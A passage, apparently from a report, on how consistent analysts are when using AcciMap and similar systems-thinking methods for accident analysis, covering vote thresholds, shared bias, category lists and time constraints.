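| Those named by at least two | 8.1 | 3.3 |
| Those named by at least three | 5.0 | 0.3 |

Combining every factor the analysts named into one list captures nearly all the real factors, but most of the list is irrelevant. Keeping only the factors that at least two analysts named gives a list with more of the real factors and a smaller share of irrelevant ones than a single analyst's list.

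The calculation assumes that the analysts make mistakes independently. If they all use the same manual, or all know the outcome, they may make the same mistake, and counting votes will then make it look well supported. Choosing analysts who use different methods would help, but the *Sewol* studies suggest that those analysts might identify few of the same factors, so a rule that required two votes could discard most of what they found.

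A vote can also eliminate an important factor that only one person noticed. In the drone example, perhaps only one of five analysts might ask where the flights took place and discover the effect of the buildings. It is better to treat such a factor as a hypothesis, which the investigators could test by checking the flight records or simulating the swarm with and without the effect of the buildings.

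Different perspectives do not explain all the disagreement, because people in the Uber trial drew different AcciMap links when they analysed the same material again a month later. Some may have learned from the second round of training, but a method that gives the same person such different results needs improvement. The study suggests more training, and software that prompts analysts to consider possible links.

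A standard list of categories may also help. In a doctoral thesis on IT-related incidents in healthcare, Igene (2021) argues that adding categories specific to that field would make AcciMap more reliable and valid. Such categories would probably make analysts more consistent, but could also make them less likely to notice anything outside the list. An analyst whose list included "faulty sensor" and "inadequate training" but not "too many neighbours" might classify every other factor in the drone collision correctly and still leave out the bunching.

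All these options take time. *Evaluating the use of systems thinking methods in healthcare* reports that lack of time was the barrier people mentioned most often when they used AcciMap and Net-HARMS at work. An organisation that struggles to find time for one analysis is unlikely to run five. It could instead ask a second analyst to draw only the links between the factors, since AcciMap users disagreed most about those.
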